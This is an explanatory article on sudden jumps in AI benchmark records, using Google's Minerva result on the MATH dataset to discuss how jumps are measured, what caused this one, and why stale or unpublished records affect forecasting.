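# Sudden jumps in AI benchmark scores: the Minerva result on MATH and what such jumps mean for forecasting

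## What a benchmark record is and what counts as a jump

On 30 June 2022 a team at Google reported that its language model Minerva had solved 50.3% of the test problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The best published score until then was 6.9%. Professional forecasters had expected 12.7% for that date, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, piece by piece, which lets it write things such as a letter or an attempt at a mathematics problem. Its parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and people use their count as a rough measure of the model's size. The prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*) made Minerva by training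 PaLM further, mostly on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. PaLM was an existing Google model with 540 billion parameters in its largest version.

### Benchmarks and records

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) add in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that a research community has usually agreed to use it as a shared standard. The tasks make up the test set, in which each example pairs an input with the desired output. The test set is kept separate from the training data because a model that had seen the answers in training could simply repeat them. The scoring rule reduces the model's outputs to one number, which on MATH is the share of problems with a correct final answer.

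The record on a benchmark, also called the state of the art, is the best published score at a given date. A higher score inside a company leaves the record where it is until somebody publishes it. And because the record is a best-so-far figure, it can never fall. If researchers publish scores s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on at dates t₁, t₂, t₃, the record at date t is

R(t) = the largest sᵢ with tᵢ ≤ t.

The record R(t) changes only when a published result exceeds it, and then it rises all at once on the day of publication. A plot of the record over time is therefore always a staircase, even if the ability of the best systems grows a little every day. Since every increase in the record is sudden, only the height of a step relative to the other steps on the same plot needs explaining.

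*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes three patterns of progress in results collected from thousands of language and vision benchmarks: steady growth, an early rise followed by a long halt, and a long flat stretch that ends in a burst. It is hard to tell what is causing a flat stretch while it lasts. The technology may have stalled, researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark, or there may be no room left for scores to improve.

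*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top systems score near its observed ceiling and so close together that the differences could be chance. By the paper's index, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. MATH is also saturated. In January 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard based on 500 of the problems, were Gemini 3 Pro with 96.4%, Grok 4 with 96.2% and GPT 5 with 96.0%. The gap from first to third is two problems, while the sampling error on a score of 96.4%, √(0.964 × 0.036 / 500), is about 0.8 percentage points, or four problems. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

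Akhtar and colleagues use a separate term, stagnation, for when the top systems score close together but well below the ceiling. They note that scores on a stagnated benchmark can start rising again when a new kind of model arrives, and cite the Minerva paper in support.

### The MATH dataset

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gathered 12,500 problems from American school competitions, including the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder AIME, for *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). They used 7,500 for the training set and 5,000 for the test set. The problems cover prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Each has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, relative to its subject. The first questions in a contest for younger pupils are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5. Epoch AI's *MATH Level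 5* counts 1,324 level 5 problems in the test set.

In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble, and three identical yellow ones. How many different groups of two can he choose? He can choose two yellows in one way, or two different colours out of four in six ways, so the answer is 7.

The model must put its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the correct answer, allowing for harmless variations such as 0.5 for 1/2. Only the final answer is scored, so a model can get the point despite faulty reasoning, or lose it by slipping in the last addition after reasoning well. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues print a solution by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that gets the algebra of a minimisation problem wrong but still ends on the correct value, 8.

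Later testers have changed the marking program. Lewkowycz and colleagues used algebra software that accepts 1/√3 and √3/3 as the same number, and Vals AI dropped the original program for one it found much more reliable. Such changes could easily reorder models that score 96%, but they can't account for much of Minerva's rise, because Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the largest PaLM in the same study, before its further training, and it scored only 8.8%.

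Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to each of six university students to see how hard they are for people. The students had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and three others got between 13 and 15. A former contestant in the national olympiad got 18, as did a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose only errors were in arithmetic. The sample is tiny, but it gives a rough idea of how a score of 50% compares with human performance.

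The language models of 2021 did far worse. The paper that introduced MATH gave seven main results for versions of GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3, ranging from 3.0% to 6.9%. Size seemed to help very little. A GPT-2 with fifteen times as many parameters as the smallest one scored 1.5 percentage points higher. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% if accuracy kept rising with size at that rate. The largest Minerva model scored 50.3% with about 5 × 10¹¹ parameters.

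### Points, log-odds and years

The simplest measure of a step is the difference in percentage points. A rise from 6.9% to 50.3% is 43.4 points, or roughly 2,170 more of the 5,000 test problems solved. But a record of 95% can rise by at most 5 points, so ranking steps by points favours benchmarks that were in the middle of their range. A rise from 90% to 95% also counts as only 5 points, even though it halves the number of errors.

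Log-odds remove the walls. The odds of a score p are p/(1 − p), the number of right answers for every wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, ln(p/(1 − p)). For Minerva's step:

- at 6.9% the odds are 0.069/0.931 = 0.074, and the log-odds are −2.60
- at 50.3% they are 0.503/0.497 = 1.012, and the log-odds are 0.01

Minerva's rise in log-odds is about 2.6. A rise from 90% to 95% takes the odds from 9 to 19, so the rise in log-odds is ln(19/9), or about 0.75. Minerva's step is nearly nine times as large as that one in percentage points, but three and a half times as large in log-odds. A rise from 40% to 60%, which looks dramatic on a chart, is 0.81 in log-odds, only slightly larger than the rise from 90% to 95%.

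The log-odds scale has its own weakness at very low scores. Going from 1% to 3% is a rise of 1.1 in log-odds, but on a test of 500 problems it means only ten more correct answers, and a more lenient marking program might account for several of those. A benchmark's true limits are also not always 0% and 100%. Ott and colleagues point out that random guessing scores 50% on a balanced test with two possible answers, and that mislabelled examples can put a perfect score out of reach. Guessing is unlikely to raise scores much on MATH, since a model has to produce the answer rather than pick it from a list.

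Neither measure accounts for time. A 20-point rise is a larger departure from the trend on a benchmark that had been gaining 1 point a year than on one that had been gaining 15. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, built a measure that reflects this for its study of sudden advances in technology, from ships to explosives. As its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, the researchers divide the size of a step by the previous yearly rate of progress, then subtract the years that actually passed. In their example, a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year stands at 600, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit increase equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so subtracting the 5 years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) classes a step of 10 to 100 years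 as moderate and anything above that as large. The researchers call a discontinuity robust if they judge that it clearly departs from an established trend.

For a forecaster, this is the most natural of the three measures, because it shows how much earlier a result arrived than expected from the previous trend. MATH had no previous trend, because all the early scores came out in a single paper, and Lewkowycz and colleagues still gave 6.9% as the published record in 2022. A rate of progress can't be calculated from one date. AI Impacts excludes such cases because a point with fewer than two earlier results has no prior trend to compare it with.

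A second result would not have helped much. Lewkowycz and colleagues also ran two models that were not their own improved ones, the original PaLM at 8.8% and OpenAI's davinci-002 at 19.1%. Suppose that somebody had published one of these scores a year after the first MATH results, so that the record had a slope. The table gives the years of earlier progress that Minerva's 50.3% would then have represented, first if the trend is a straight line and then if it is growth by a constant percentage each year. (The few months between the imagined result and Minerva would come off each figure.)

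| Imagined record after one year | Straight line | Constant percentage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8% (PaLM) | 22 years | 7 years |
| 19.1% (davinci-002) | 2.6 years | 1 year |

The same achievement counts as a moderate discontinuity in one cell and as almost none in another. The cells differ only in which model someone happened to test and which curve the analyst drew through two points.

Short histories have this effect on famous cases too. In 2010 and 2011, every entrant in the ImageNet competition for labelling photographs got at least 25% of them wrong. In 2012, AlexNet, the neural network that many people credit with starting the deep-learning boom, got 16.4% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* rates this improvement as below the ten-year threshold, relative to the previous two years of competition. With only those two years for comparison,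 the verdict depends almost entirely on how much the best entry improved between 2010 and 2011, and a smaller improvement could have reversed it.

Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress requires results from at least three dates, two to establish a rate and a third to compare with it. Of the 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues examined, only 1,935 (51%) had results from that many dates.

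### Jumps and lumpy progress

A jump is a rise in the record, from one publication or release, that is far larger than the usual step on that benchmark. The definition has no numerical threshold, and the usual step is hard to determine when a benchmark is new. For MATH, the comparison has to be with later steps or with steps on similar benchmarks. Checking a candidate in both points and log-odds is also sensible, since each scale exaggerates changes in a different region. Minerva's rise is large on both. By the AI Impacts standard it did not break a trend, because no trend had been established. That makes it weaker evidence of sudden acceleration, and it also means that forecasters could extrapolate very little from the earlier 6.9% figure.

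Progress is lumpy when a few large steps make up much of the total gain. Ott and colleagues measure a single step by dividing it by the total gain from the first result on the benchmark to the best one so far. If the 96.4% on Vals AI's 500 problems can stand in for a score on the full test set, the record on MATH has risen 89.5 points since 2021, and Minerva's 43.4-point gain is 48% of that. In log-odds the share is 44%. For comparison, AI Impacts studied technologies that its researchers had picked because they looked likely to contain jumps. Large robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of total progress on average in those technologies, and 38% in the trends that had at least one.

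## How Minerva raised the MATH record from 6.9% to 50.3%

### The 2021 extrapolation

The estimate that a score of 40% would take 10³⁵ parameters comes from extrapolating GPT-2's results. Hendrycks and colleagues tested versions with 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 5.4%, 6.2%, 6.4% and 6.9%. They assumed a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points. The score rose 1.5 points from the smallest model to the largest, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the 33 points needed to reach 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, from 1.5 × 10⁹ parameters to roughly 10³⁵. Hendrycks and colleagues called this impractical and concluded that large gains on MATH would need new algorithms.

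The forecast in "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" was not far off about the effect of model size alone. Extending the trend in GPT-2's scores to 540 billion parameters gives a score of about 10%, and the PaLM model of that size scored 8.8%. Some of the agreement is luck. The GPT-2 models had trained on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, and PaLM had not. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM model scored only 1.5%, where the GPT-2 trend gives nearly 8%, and PaLM's scores rose about three times as fast with size as GPT-2's. But even at PaLM's rate, reaching 40% would have taken about 3 × 10¹⁹ parameters, roughly fifty million times as many as the largest PaLM model had.

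The failed assumption was that only model size would change, while the training text and the way models produced their answers would stay the same. Hendrycks and colleagues already had a strong hint that the training text mattered. Before training their GPT-2 models on the MATH problems, they had trained them on 23 gigabytes of mathematical exercises, including over 100,000 from the teaching site Khan Academy and about five million generated by scripts. The smallest GPT-2 then did about as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times its size that had trained on the MATH problems but not these exercises.

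Hendrycks and colleagues' evidence about how models should answer was misleading. When the largest GPT-2 wrote out a full solution before its answer, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that one early mistake made the later steps wrong too, and thought that written steps might start to help once models made fewer mistakes. Even a GPT-2 model given the whole official solution except the final answer got only about 40% of the answers right.

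### Training text with the formulas left in

Lewkowycz and colleagues took three PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and trained them further on the same task but with mostly mathematical text. The mathematical text totaled 38.5 billion tokens, which are the fragments of words and symbols that a language model processes. About 21 billion of these came from 1.2 million scientific papers on the preprint server arXiv, and 17.5 billion came from web pages with mathematical content. The team also mixed in 5% general text from PaLM's original training data.

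The team took unusual care over the formulas. Dyer and Gur-Ari explain in *Minerva* (2022), Google's announcement of the model, that standard software for cleaning up web text often strips out the symbols and formatting that give a formula its meaning. If E = mc² loses its raised 2, a model can learn little from it. The team searched for pages whose code contained signs of mathematical typesetting and extracted the formulas in their original notation, much of it LaTeX, the standard typesetting language of mathematics. MATH problems are in LaTeX too, so the further training also made the models familiar with the notation of the test.

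The largest of the three models got the least training. The 8-billion-parameter model processed 164 billion tokens, about four passes through the collection, and the 62-billion-parameter model processed 109 billion. The 540-billion-parameter model processed only 26 billion, less than one full pass, and even that took 29 days. Lewkowycz and colleagues describe it as "highly undertrained" relative to the other two. It set the record, but would probably have scored higher with more of the same text.

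### Four worked examples and a vote

The prompt for every MATH problem began with the same four worked examples. One asks for the domain of an expression with two square roots, and another asks for a determinant. A third asks how many times a man must lift a pair of lighter weights to match his usual total, and the last involves a pair of simultaneous equations. Each example has a full solution, then a set phrase giving the final answer, then the words "I hope it is correct". The models copied this format, so the marking program could find their final answers.

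Minerva used chain-of-thought prompting, in which researchers show a model worked solutions so that it writes out its steps before it answers. Minerva had no calculator or other software, so it had to do all its arithmetic in the text of the solution.

Lewkowycz and colleagues scored the models in two ways. In the first, the model wrote a single solution to each problem, always choosing the most probable next token. In the second, called majority voting, it wrote many solutions, choosing tokens partly at random so that the solutions varied, and the most common final answer was scored. The team sampled 256 solutions per problem from each of the two smaller models and 64 from the largest.

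| Parameters | PaLM, single answer | Minerva, single answer | Minerva, majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva, at 14.1%, beat a PaLM model with more than sixty times as many parameters. But model size still mattered after the further training. The team compared the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter Minerva models on 216 problems where each model had a fairly clear most common answer and only one model's answer was right. The larger model was right on 201 and the smaller on 15. Of the smaller model's 201 errors, 82 were faulty reasoning, 70 were calculation mistakes and 22 came from misreading the question.

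### How much each step contributed

For the 540-billion model, the scores divide the rise from the old record into three steps.

| Step | Scores | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 2021 record to PaLM | 6.9% to 8.8% | 1.9 | 0.26 |
| Further training | 8.8% to 33.6% | 24.8 | 1.66 |
| Majority voting | 33.6% to 50.3% | 16.7 | 0.69 |
| Total | 6.9% to 50.3% | 43.4 | 2.61 |

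Further training accounts for more of the gain than voting does, by 57% to 38% when the gain is measured in percentage points and by 63% to 27% in log-odds. The exact shares depend on the order of the steps, because the table measures what voting added to a model that had already had the further training. Lewkowycz and colleagues did not report how voting would have changed the original PaLM's score on MATH.

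The three Minerva models allow a rough guess at how much voting would have helped the largest PaLM, because voting had a very regular effect on them. It added 11.3 percentage points to the smallest model's score, 15.8 to the middle one's and 16.7 to the largest one's, but in log-odds the gains were 0.73, 0.70 and 0.69. A gain of 0.69 doubles the odds of a correct answer. If voting had also doubled the odds for the largest PaLM, its score would have gone from 8.8% to about 16%. So if voting comes first, it adds only 7 points and the further training adds 34. If the further training comes first, it adds 25 points and voting adds 17. The final score is the same in either order, and under this assumption each step's share of the gain in log-odds is also the same.

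The assumption may overestimate PaLM. Voting picks the most common answer, and a model that is right 9% of the time may seldom give the correct answer more often than any wrong one.

The table doesn't show the effect of chain-of-thought prompting. PaLM's prompt contained the same four worked examples as Minerva's, so their effect is already included in PaLM's 8.8%. Measuring it would require running Minerva without written steps in its answers. The effect may well have been large, and it probably depended on the further training, since written steps had lowered GPT-2's score in 2021. If further training made the written steps reliable enough to help, part of the 24.8-point gain came from the training and the prompting together, and no ordering of the two changes can separate their contributions.

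The small first step, from GPT-2's 6.9% to PaLM's 8.8%, also combines several changes, in model size, original training text, prompt and marking program. GPT-2 had also trained on the MATH training problems. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tried that training on their 8-billion-parameter models, it raised PaLM's score from 1.5% to 5.6%, but Minerva's best score afterward was 13.4%, down from 14.1%. Apparently Minerva had already learned from its broad collection of mathematical text whatever it could have learned from the 7,500 training problems. The more lenient marking program added about 1 point.

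### Why voting helps and where it stops

Voting works when the wrong solutions are spread over many different answers, so that the right answer is the most common one. For example, a test might have two problems. On problem A, 40% of the model's solutions are right and the rest are spread evenly over six wrong answers. In 64 solutions, the right answer should come up about 26 times and each wrong answer about 6 times, so the right answer wins more than 99.9% of the time. On problem B, 20% of the solutions are right, but 50% make the same mistake. The right answer should come up about 13 times and the mistake 32 times, so the mistake almost always wins. One solution per problem would score 30% on average, while voting would score about 50%, because it gains about 60 percentage points on A and loses about 20 on B.

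The 8-billion-parameter Minerva model made this kind of mistake on the equation √400 = √81 + √n. The equation simplifies to 20 = 9 + √n, so n is 121. The model dropped the square roots and solved 400 = 81 + n, which gives 319. More samples don't help when the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the right answer.

This is also why the benefit levels off. Extra samples only make it clearer which answer is the most common, and once that is settled, they change nothing. On MATH, 64 samples gave 97% of the accuracy that voting reached with large numbers of samples. For the 62-billion model, going from 64 to 256 samples therefore added only about a percentage point while using four times the computation.

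Lewkowycz and colleagues also worked out roughly how close a vote can be before 64 samples fail to settle it. If an answer has a true share p of all the solutions the model might write, its share among k samples will typically be off by about √(p(1 − p)/k). To be reasonably sure of the winner, the gap between the top two answers should be more than two such errors for each of them. In the worst case both shares are near one half, and with k = 64 the gap has to exceed

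2 × (0.5/8) + 2 × (0.5/8) = 0.25,

or 25 percentage points. Four times as many samples would halve that. The bound is pessimistic for most problems, where the leading answers have smaller shares and smaller errors.

Voting missed many correct answers that the model had produced. For 84.5% of the test problems, at least one of the 62-billion-parameter model's 256 solutions ended on the correct answer, nearly twice the 43.4% it scored by voting. The team read 25 solutions that were the only ones to get the right answer on problems where voting had failed, and judged that roughly 30% of them used faulty reasoning. But most of the gap reflected real successes, so a better way of choosing among the samples could raise the score without changing the model. Choosing the solution to which the model assigned the highest probability scored only 23.8%, against 42.0% for voting under the same marking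 rules.

### Memorised answers and lucky ones

Some MATH problems are on the web with their solutions, so a model trained on web pages could have memorised them. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked for this in three ways, all on the 62-billion-parameter model.

The researchers first searched the training text for copies of MATH problems. They took the 100 correctly answered problems whose winning answers had the most votes, reasoning that a memorised answer would come up repeatedly, and compared them with every 500-character stretch of the web pages. They read the 250 closest matches. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems. The search did not cover the scientific papers or PaLM's original training text, and it could have missed a thoroughly reworded copy.

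Next they rewrote 20 problems that the model had solved, changing either the wording or the numbers. A model that had memorised the originals should do worse on the altered versions, but accuracy was similar before and after the changes. With 20 problems, this test could only have detected large-scale memorisation.

The last check covered all 5,000 test problems. The team measured how closely the model's correct solutions resembled the official ones, using a standard 0-to-100 score for shared word sequences. On 160 problems (3.2%), at least one solution scored 80 or more. These solutions tended to be short, which makes close resemblance likely anyway. Removing the most similar solutions and recounting the votes had little effect on accuracy.

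None of this rules out memorisation in the 540-billion-parameter model, which set the record. It had more capacity to memorise, though it saw far less of the new text. Poland's national mathematics exam is better evidence, because it took place in May 2022, four months after the date of the newest web pages in the training data. Excluding three questions that relied on graphs, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 57%, equal to the previous year's national average, and the 540-billion-parameter model scored 65%. The exam is easier than MATH, but the models can't have got their marks by recalling the answers.

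Some of Minerva's correct answers came from faulty reasoning. To estimate how often this happened, the team chose 100 random MATH problems, 20 from each difficulty level, and read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions. About 8% of the solutions with a correct final answer had wrong or incomplete reasoning, after weighting the levels by how often the model was right. The rate was under 5% at level 1 and 30% at level 5. The level 5 figure is based on at most 20 solutions, so its sampling error is at least 10 percentage points.

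If the same 8% of right answers came from faulty reasoning in the largest model with voting, it would have properly solved about 46% of the problems. The previous record of 6.9% would also fall, since GPT-2 reached some of its right answers by faulty reasoning too.

### The record after Minerva

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 42.2% on MATH in its basic form. This was below Minerva's record but well above the 33.6% that Minerva reached with a single answer per problem. A more elaborate prompting method raised GPT-4's score to 53.9% that spring.

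The next big step came in May 2023, when OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) applied much the same method as Minerva to a stronger starting model, GPT-4. OpenAI trained GPT-4 further on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, a much smaller and more strictly filtered collection than Google's, and then on its own correct solutions so that it would write one step per line. With majority voting, the resulting model scored 69.6%.

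They also found a better way to choose among samples. People labelled about 800,000 steps in the model's solutions as good, bad or neutral, and a second model, called a reward model, learned from these labels to estimate the chance that every step of a solution was correct. Submitting the solution with the highest estimate raised the score to 78.2%. But the labelled data included solutions to 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems, which left only 500 for the evaluation. The forecasting questions about MATH did not allow training on test problems, so the official record for those questions on 30 June 2023 was 69.6%.

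That figure comes from the same 500 problems, so it has a sampling error of about 2 points. Lightman and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 had seen some of the test problems in its original training. They found no clear signs of memorisation, and the reward model beat voting on recent exam questions too, but they could not rule out that memorisation had raised the scores slightly.

In August 2023, Zhou, Wang and colleagues reported a score of 84.3% on MATH in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*. Code Interpreter was a version of GPT-4 that could write a short program, run it, read the output and try again if something looked wrong. It scored 69.7% with one answer per problem. Prompting it to check its answer with code raised the score to 73.5%. Voting over 16 solutions, with more weight for those that had passed the model's own check, raised it to 84.3%.

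Much of the gain came from letting the model run code. Allowing it to run code once per problem raised its score by 6.9 points compared with a ban on code, and allowing it repeatedly raised the score further. When the model checked its answer in words instead of code, it scored 69.3%, no better than without checking.

Forecasters excluded all three Code Interpreter results because their questions assumed that models had no calculator or similar tool, a condition stated in early 2022. The contests behind MATH also ban calculators. Such tools make a considerable difference on AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program can often try all 1,000 possible answers, which tests the ability to write a short script more than the ability to solve the problem.

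| Published | System | Score | Status under the forecasting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Minerva with voting | 50.3% | counted |
| May 2023 | GPT-4 after further training, with voting | 69.6% | counted |
| May 2023 | Same model, with a reward model choosing | 78.2% | excluded (test problems in training) |
| August 2023 | GPT-4 Code Interpreter, one answer | 69.7% | excluded (tools) |
| August 2023 | Code Interpreter with self-checks | 73.5% | excluded (tools) |
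| August 2023 | Code Interpreter with self-checks and voting | 84.3% | excluded (tools) |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | about 95% | counted |

OpenAI's o1 was a reasoning model, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett asked for the best result by 2025. o1's score came just in time to count, and the question closed on 1 January 2025 with an official answer of 94.8%. The rise from 69.6% to 94.8% took sixteen months. It was 25 points, a little over half of Minerva's gain, but 2.1 in log-odds, about four fifths of Minerva's.

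Vals AI measured only 90.4% for o1 on its 500 problems, and noted that newer models may have trained on the test problems, which have been public for years. By its last update in January 2026, models far smaller than Minerva were scoring close to 100%. OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, with about 20 billion parameters, scored 94.2%. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached 44.4%, above the 40% that Hendrycks and colleagues had calculated would require 10³⁵ parameters.

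## Progress that went unmeasured or unpublished before a jump

The 6.9% MATH score that Minerva beat in June 2022 came from a GPT-2 model tested the year before. OpenAI was already offering the public much stronger models when Minerva came out, but Lewkowycz and colleagues found no published MATH score for any of them.

### A stale record

They therefore ran the test themselves. OpenAI's davinci-002, answering each problem once under the same conditions as Minerva, scored 19.1%. That divides the jump into progress that already existed and progress that came with Minerva:

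50.3 − 6.9 = (19.1 − 6.9) + (50.3 − 19.1)

43.4 = 12.2 + 31.2

So 28% of the jump measured in percentage points, or 44% measured in log-odds, had already happened, and anyone with access to davinci-002 could have detected it.

The true share is probably larger, because Minerva's 50.3% came from majority voting and davinci-002's 19.1% did not. Voting roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer for all three Minerva models. If it had done the same for davinci-002, that model would have scored about 32%, and 58% of the jump in percentage points (71% in log-odds) would have been achievable before Minerva.

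Doubling the odds of a correct answer is a reasonable guess for other models too. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced majority voting and tested it on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Voting multiplied the odds by 1.8 to 2.4 for each of the five models tested, including one that started at only 4.1%. GSM8K problems are much easier than those in MATH, though, and the wrong answers may be spread out differently.

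The professional forecasters made their predictions in August and September 2021, before davinci-002 came out, so its progress was part of what they had to predict. But someone checking the record in June 2022 would have seen a score of 6.9% and had no way of telling that it was out of date.

*A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems* (Drori, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gave the one strong hint of the jump. A version dated 1 June 2022 reported results on 90 MATH problems, 15 from each of six subjects, leaving out geometry and anything that needed an image or a proof. Davinci-002 solved 23 (25.5%). Codex, an OpenAI model with further training on computer code, solved 65 (72.2%) when the researchers asked it to write a program for each problem and then ran the program. When a program failed, they showed Codex similar problems with working programs and let it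 try again, which brought the total to 73 (81.1%). Retrying only the failures requires knowing the right answers, so 72.2% is the fairer figure.

Most of the programs called on SymPy, a software package for algebra. *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (2022) objects that SymPy solves the problems and the neural network does not. The forecasting questions ruled out such tools, and Lewkowycz and colleagues set the result aside as hard to compare with theirs. Still, Codex had to work out what a problem was asking before it could write a program for it, and it managed this for most of the sample. That is difficult to square with the impression a record of 6.9% gives. (Drori and colleagues put the previous record at 8.8%, so even that number was not settled.)

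### Ingredients that arrived one at a time

Minerva combined PaLM, chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting with further training on mathematical text. Google researchers had already published the first three separately, with chain-of-thought prompting appearing early in 2022 and majority voting in March. Wang and colleagues tested majority voting on a dozen sets of problems, but not on MATH. Many people may have thought MATH was too hard to bother with. When the dataset came out, at least one person told its makers that it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

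GSM8K had a different history, because researchers tested most of these ingredients on it as they appeared.

| Result on GSM8K | Score | Step in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 after training on 7,500 examples (2021) | 35% | |
| The same, with a second model checking its solutions (2021) | 55% | 20 |
| PaLM with chain-of-thought prompting (2022) | 56.5% | 1.5 |
| PaLM with majority voting (2022) | 74.4% | 17.9 |
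| Minerva with majority voting (June 2022) | 78.5% | 4.1 |

The total rise is 43.5 points, almost exactly what Minerva added to the MATH record in one go. On GSM8K, Minerva added only 4. (The 35% and the 55% come from the same paper, so the published record really began at 55%.)

The comparison somewhat understates Minerva's contribution on MATH. Further training raised the largest model's single-answer score on GSM8K only from 56.5% to 58.8%, but it nearly quadrupled the model's score on MATH. Minerva's own gain on MATH would therefore have been larger than 4 points no matter what anyone had published earlier.

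To illustrate how much larger, the next table gives an invented history in which somebody ran each new model or method on MATH as soon as it appeared. It assumes that voting always doubles the odds.

| When | Newly tried on MATH | Imagined record | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-2 trained on MATH problems | 6.9% | measured |
| Early 2022 | Written steps, older models | 6.9% | GPT-2 fell to 5.3% when it wrote out its steps |
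| March 2022 | Majority voting, older models | 10% | 5.3% with the odds doubled |
| First half of 2022 | PaLM with voting | 16% | measured 8.8%, with the odds doubled |
| By June 2022 | davinci-002 with voting | 32% | measured 19.1%, with the odds doubled |
| 30 June 2022 | Minerva with voting | 50.3% | measured |

Minerva still makes the largest step in points in this history, but the step is 18 points instead of 43. The step is 0.76 in log-odds, slightly less than the 0.89 for davinci-002.

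The 10% is the least certain figure in the table, since nobody has shown that voting helps a model as weak as GPT-2 on problems this hard. If somebody had tested davinci-002 before PaLM, PaLM would never have held the record, and the record would have risen from 10% to 32% in a single step of 22 points. Neither issue affects Minerva's 18-point step, which depends only on how much voting would have helped davinci-002. If voting had not helped davinci-002 at all, Minerva's step would have been 31 points.

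### New benchmarks and neglected ones

A benchmark's early records might jump because few people have tried it yet. LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from a novel, is a good case for checking this. Paperno and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, kept only about one in 25 of the passages they considered. They kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed the missing word from the whole passage and none of ten others guessed it from the final sentence alone, even with three tries. An earlier filter had removed passages where simple language models guessed the word.

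The best language model that Paperno and colleagues trained scored 0.1%. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage scored 7.3%, which was the first record. Paperno and colleagues called their evaluation "very preliminary" and noted that they had built the test in a way that standard language models were bound to fail.

Four months later, *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reported a score of 49.0%. The rise was 41.7 points, or 2.5 in log-odds, nearly as large as Minerva's on both scales. Chu and colleagues had noticed that the missing word appears earlier in the passage 83% of the time. Choosing the passage's most frequent word, ignoring common ones such as "the", scored 11.7%, more than any method in the original paper. They then trained several existing reading-comprehension models, which pick an answer out of a text, on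 1.6 million passages in which the missing word appeared earlier. The weakest scored 21.7% and the best 49.0%.

Almost none of this was progress in predicting words in general. On a control set of ordinary passages from the same novels, Chu and colleagues' best model scored 9.3%, while a plain language model from the original paper had scored 21.9%. The new models could only choose words from the passage, and ordinary passages seldom contain the right word. The jump came from applying an existing type of model to a test that nobody had yet worked on seriously.

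Later gains were smaller. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019) lists a result of 56.25% and then 63.24% for GPT-2, the record in 2019. The record had risen 14 points since October 2016, a third as much as in the first jump, although it was still well below the 86% that Chu and colleagues estimated for a human reader.

GSM8K was also new, but its first record was much harder to beat. GSM8K's makers had trained a second large model to check the first one's solutions, and PaLM with chain-of-thought prompting improved on their result by only 1.5 points. The effort behind the first record probably matters more than the benchmark's age. The best result in the MATH paper also took some effort, but it came from a model that was small even for 2021.

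Scores on old benchmarks can jump for the same reason. Wang and colleagues list a 2015 result of 60.5% as the best earlier score on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. PaLM with chain-of-thought prompting scored 94.7%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. But old records are not always easy to beat. The record on AddSub, another set, was 94.9% and came from the same 2015 paper. None of the models Wang and colleagues tested beat it, with or without voting.

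### Results that companies hold back

Companies can also measure a score and not publish it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. One participant in a 2022 forecasting tournament skipped the question on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

Long gaps between publications make the jumps in published scores larger, while a constant delay only makes the same jumps appear later. Suppose a company's best model gains 2 points a month on some benchmark. If the company publishes every monthly score seven months late, the published record is always 14 points behind, but it still rises 2 points at a time. If the company publishes only every seventh month, the record rises 14 points at once.

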